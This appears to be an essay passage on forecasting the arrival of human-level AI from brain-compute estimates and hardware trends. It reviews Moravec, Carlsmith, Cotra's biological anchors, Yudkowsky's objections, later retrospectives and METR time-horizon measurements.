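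One objection is that the gap between ten and a billion compares two different things. The sensory figure measures raw signals, which are highly repetitive because neighbouring points in a scene usually look alike and change little from one moment to the next. The figure for behaviour includes only what the task requires. A typist also stays upright, breathes and adjusts the force of each finger, and counting these movements would give a higher rate. The estimate of ten bits therefore describes only how fast people make deliberate choices within a task.

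Output in bits per second is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a choice that carries few bits can take a lot of computation. Choosing one of the 20 possible first moves in chess conveys at most 4.3 bits. Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions in the three minutes before such a move, which gives an output of about 0.02 bits a second. A program that made a random move every second would output about 180 times as many bits a second and would lose to it.

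The estimate is still a reason to doubt that faster input would make people think faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* applies the estimate to brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain through implanted electrodes. More electrodes can record more signals, but the user may need just as long to decide what to do next.

### The same brain with better methods

People who lived 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, yet none of them could do long division. A child today can learn it within a few years because other people worked out the numerals and the procedure and passed them on. Learning changes the connections between the child's neurons but doesn't require a larger or denser brain. Writing also helps, because the child can put intermediate results on paper instead of holding them all in memory, much as a language model does when it writes out its steps.

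Education can make a person much more capable while the number and density of their neurons stay the same. This counts as greater intelligence on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the educated person can reach more goals. It may not count on Chollet's measure, because lessons are a form of experience.

Culture still depends on brains, because people had to invent the methods it passes on. Place-value numerals and long division took many people many generations to develop, and the human population grew enormously over that time. A person can benefit from these methods without any additional neurons, but humanity had far more neurons at work as it developed them.

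## Can the date of human-level AI be read off the growth of hardware?

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that home computers would match the processing power of the human brain before 2030. Forecasters get such a date by estimating how many operations a brain performs per second, then extending the trend in computer prices until a machine of that speed becomes affordable. The result is a date for human-level AI only if the right software arrives at about the same time as the hardware, and most disagreement over these forecasts is about that assumption.

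### From a retina to a brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do similar work. A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second.

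The last step is the weakest. By Moravec's figures, the brain has only a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would give 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he switched from neurons to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. It is unclear whether a larger neuron does proportionally more computing, and both methods assume that the rest of the brain works much like a retina.

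Moravec checked his figure for the brain against chess. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so he rated Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, at about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second. That is a thirtieth of that figure, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain's figure were 10^16 instructions a second, the efficiency would be about one in 3,000, which sounds just as plausible for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess.

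The check also depends on the chess program. If Hippke is right that a 486 with modern software could play at Kasparov's level, a chip with roughly 10^8 instructions a second can match Deep Blue at chess. If the brain plays chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, its total capacity would then be 3 × 10^9 instructions a second, only three times Moravec's figure for a retina.

Moravec argues that software follows hardware. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines AI researchers used stayed at about a million instructions a second, because shrinking budgets were split among more groups. He blames this for the field's slow progress. After 1990 the researchers' machines doubled in power every year, reaching 500 million instructions a second by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. Hardware probably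 did limit AI in those decades, but we can't tell from this history how much of the later progress came from better methods.

In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose hardware was supposed to determine progress in AI. If progress depended on the median researcher's computer, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies have since done something a little like this by concentrating their chips on a few very large training runs. A forecast based on the price of a home computer doesn't capture this change.

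Moravec had been making these forecasts for over twenty years, and both the target and the date had moved.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
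| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | By about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, he asked for ten times the speed at a tenth of the price, which made the target a hundred times harder to reach. The date hardly changed because computing prices had started to fall faster. When computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the target moves the date by less than seven years.

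### Estimates of 10^16 and 10^15

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a more cautious figure of 10^16 operations a second. He expected affordable machines of that speed around 2020 but human-level AI only in 2029, because he thought researchers would need the extra years to learn how the brain works by scanning it. His date depends on progress in neuroscience as well as hardware. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also draws on both estimates of the brain's processing power and possible ways of creating the software, and makes a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

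The most thorough estimate came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems would match people. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One approach starts with the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to imitate each signal, it must perform between 10^13 and about 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second (FLOP/s) was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

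A range from 10^13 to 10^17 is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the earliest and latest dates for affordable hardware are 33 years apart. This estimate does not take software into account.

### A chip with a brain's throughput

The H100, on sale since 2022, can perform up to about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. By Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip therefore has the throughput of a brain, and the world's stock in January 2026 had the throughput of 15 million brains. But the chip alone can't do anything intelligent. When it runs a language model with random parameters, it performs as many operations per second as with a trained model of the same design, but the output is nonsense.

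This refutes the claim that brain-level throughput brings brain-level intelligence, but not the estimates by Carlsmith and Moravec of how much hardware would be enough for a suitable program. By 2004, as Moravec noted, several supercomputers had already exceeded 10^13 operations a second, his mid-1980s estimate for the brain, but none of them thought like a person.

Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for computing power that exists before anyone has found a method that can use it. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed the overhang was already enormous. He thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec thought McCarthy was badly wrong about the hardware. But Hippke's estimate for the 486 suggests that something like McCarthy's view was right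 for chess by 1994.

If there is an overhang, a good method could have large effects very quickly, because nobody would have to wait for more chips. Training a model also takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, or about 5 × 10^19 operations a second. If the finished model needs 10^16 operations a second to work at human speed, the same chips have the throughput to run about 5,000 copies as soon as training ends. Moravec also expected that big computers at a factory would do the learning and that each robot would then start out "fully educated".

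### Cotra's training anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the cost of producing the software. Instead of asking when a computer could run a brain-sized program, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train one. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report means a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main formula is

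$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra set *F* at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she judged the designs of 2020 to be less sophisticated than the brain. She estimated *P*, the number of parameters, at about 3 × 10^14, based on the usual ratio of operations to parameters in neural networks. The term *KP*^α, whose constants *K* and α were fitted to past experiments, gives the number of examples needed to train a model of that size.

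*H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that has to learn long-term planning. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about as many examples as parameters, training would take 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or roughly 10^32 operations. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

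She therefore used several horizons, along with three other ways of estimating the computing that produced human intelligence. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives these medians and weights.

| Anchor | Training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10^32 | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
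| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10^37 | 20% |
| Everything all nervous systems computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The highest anchor is thirteen powers of ten above the lowest, so the brain constrains the answer only loosely.

Even the lowest figure includes a large adjustment. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because human engineering is often less efficient than nature and partly because the unadjusted figure implied that some existing systems should already be transformative. The adjustment looks justified so far. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 training operations.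 That is over a hundred times the brain's 32-year total, but Grok-3 did not have an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. From these estimates, she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

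### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). His main argument is that brains and computers use resources so differently that the date of human-level AI can't be inferred from when computers match the brain on one quantity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't imply human-level AI should have arrived when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks counting operations has the same flaw, because the number of operations a task needs depends on the method.

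He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the old estimates irrelevant. He thought people can often predict that a technology will come eventually, as they did with flight and nuclear weapons, but can almost never predict when until it is about two years away. He thought Cotra's dates were probably too late. He once accepted even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously, according to *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the dispute.

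Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. On his reading, Cotra estimated roughly when developers could build human-level AI by training one giant model with the methods of 2020 if nothing better turned up, but did not claim that they would build it that way. He argued that within about a century, computing power would go from too little to run a brain-sized model to plenty, even by conservative estimates, and that researchers would have decades and strong incentives to solve the remaining problems. He therefore treated the forecast as a loose upper limit on the date.

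Defenders also argue that hardware limits when people can find a method. Epoch AI points out that many designs that succeeded in deep learning were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. The scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured fit this argument, because researchers with small computers could easily have overlooked them.

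On this reply, hardware is relevant to the date but doesn't determine it. Cheap computing may make a method possible to find years before anyone finds it, and a clever enough researcher may find a method that needs much less computing. Yudkowsky also has a good answer to the upper-limit argument. If researchers will probably find a cheaper method before they can afford the expensive one, the median date should be earlier than the upper limit. Cotra partly agreed, since she thought her model gave too little probability to AI arriving by other paths in the long run, but she thought it gave too much to the next few years because of obstacles such as regulation.

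### How the forecasts have done

Moravec's hardware forecast was about right on speed. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600 (about $900 in 1998 dollars), has an advertised peak of about 8 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, and the card needs a computer to run in, but 10^14 operations a second did become affordable before 2030.

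Moravec was wrong about memory. He noticed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and he estimated that the brain had the same ratio, with 10^14 synapses storing a byte each. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes has about 4,000 times less memory than that. A home computer of the 2020s with such a card matches his estimate of the brain's speed but could not hold what he thought the brain stores.

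The predictions about capabilities are harder to judge. Moravec compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic and reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He thought it would cover the peaks of social interaction, movement and hand-eye coordination within another half century, by about 2048. Part of social interaction came first, since machines could hold fluent written conversations well before they could reliably handle ordinary household objects. The dates predicted by Kurzweil (2029) and Bostrom (the first third of the century) have not passed yet either.

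Moravec's forecast was much closer than that of the AI researchers who, he says, scoffed at him and suggested a few centuries, but it is less clear that he was close for the right reason. He expected capable machines when $1,000 bought a brain's worth of operations, but the models that impressed people in the 2020s came from training runs that cost many millions of dollars. The price trend he followed helped make those runs possible, but it can't explain why developers decided to spend so much.

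Cotra's hardware figures also held up. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, so her billion-dollar run would have used 4 × 10^26, close to what the largest runs that year probably used. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says she came close on both spending and the price of computing. He draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later model, which builds on hers and adds the effect of AI systems that help with research.

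The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while the later Epoch AI estimate that Crox used is about 200% a year, which means it triples annually. She had relied mostly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, which tracked how little computing power newer programs needed to match a 2012 image classifier, and had lowered its rate because progress on a narrow test might not carry over. Alexander thinks the classifier was too easy a target to show how much new methods helped at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

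According to Alexander, she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. Between her largest run for 2025 and her medium-horizon anchor there is a gap of about 75 million. Closing it takes 14 years at the slower rate and less than eight at the faster one. Correcting the algorithms alone would raise the yearly growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold and close the gap in eight and a half years. (Cotra's own median was later than this simple calculation suggests, because she capped spending and gave a lot of weight to higher anchors.)

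Some critics had already pointed out this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, and noted that little research supported the input for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it treated each rate of improvement as a fixed number. If Cotra had used a range for each rate, a date near 2030 would have looked more likely.

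Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one bad input made its forecast wrong, because Davidson's model gives 2030 with Crox's corrected figures, which fits current opinion. But this doesn't yet confirm the method, because nobody knows whether 2030 is right. Current opinion isn't independent evidence either, since many of today's forecasters learned from Cotra's and Davidson's models. Faster growth also accounts for only part of the change in Davidson's model, moving its date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest came from Crox's judgement that the systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which lowered the assumed compute requirement from 10^36 operations to about 2 × 10^32.

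Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. Most forecasters now agree with him that Cotra's dates were probably too late. But Alexander notes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. Developers have made most of their progress by scaling up and refining the methods that Cotra considered.

### From counting operations to timing tasks

Many forecasters now start from what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. (Cotra used "horizon" to mean the wait for feedback during training.) For software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and growth sped up around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. By 2026 the best systems had horizons of many hours.

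To extend this trend to human-level AI, a forecaster has to decide which horizon would count as human-level, but doesn't need to know how many operations a brain performs. Alexander reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI systems could start to improve themselves in earnest at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. A horizon measured on METR's tasks may not mean the same in ordinary work, though. Going from one working day to one working month takes a little over four doublings, or about two and a half years at the 2019–2025 rate.

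That calculation still assumes that computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. Training compute also grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, so the trend doesn't show how the horizon would grow on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms only by running experiments that use compute. Then if compute grew half as fast, the horizon would also grow half as fast, and getting from a day to a month would take about five years. Crox expects training compute to keep its recent pace only until about 2030, because after that each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

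According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra projected effective compute, and Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE use her way of estimating the compute needed but add AI systems that take over part of the research. The less those systems rely on experiments to find better algorithms, the less a shortage of chips would delay progress.
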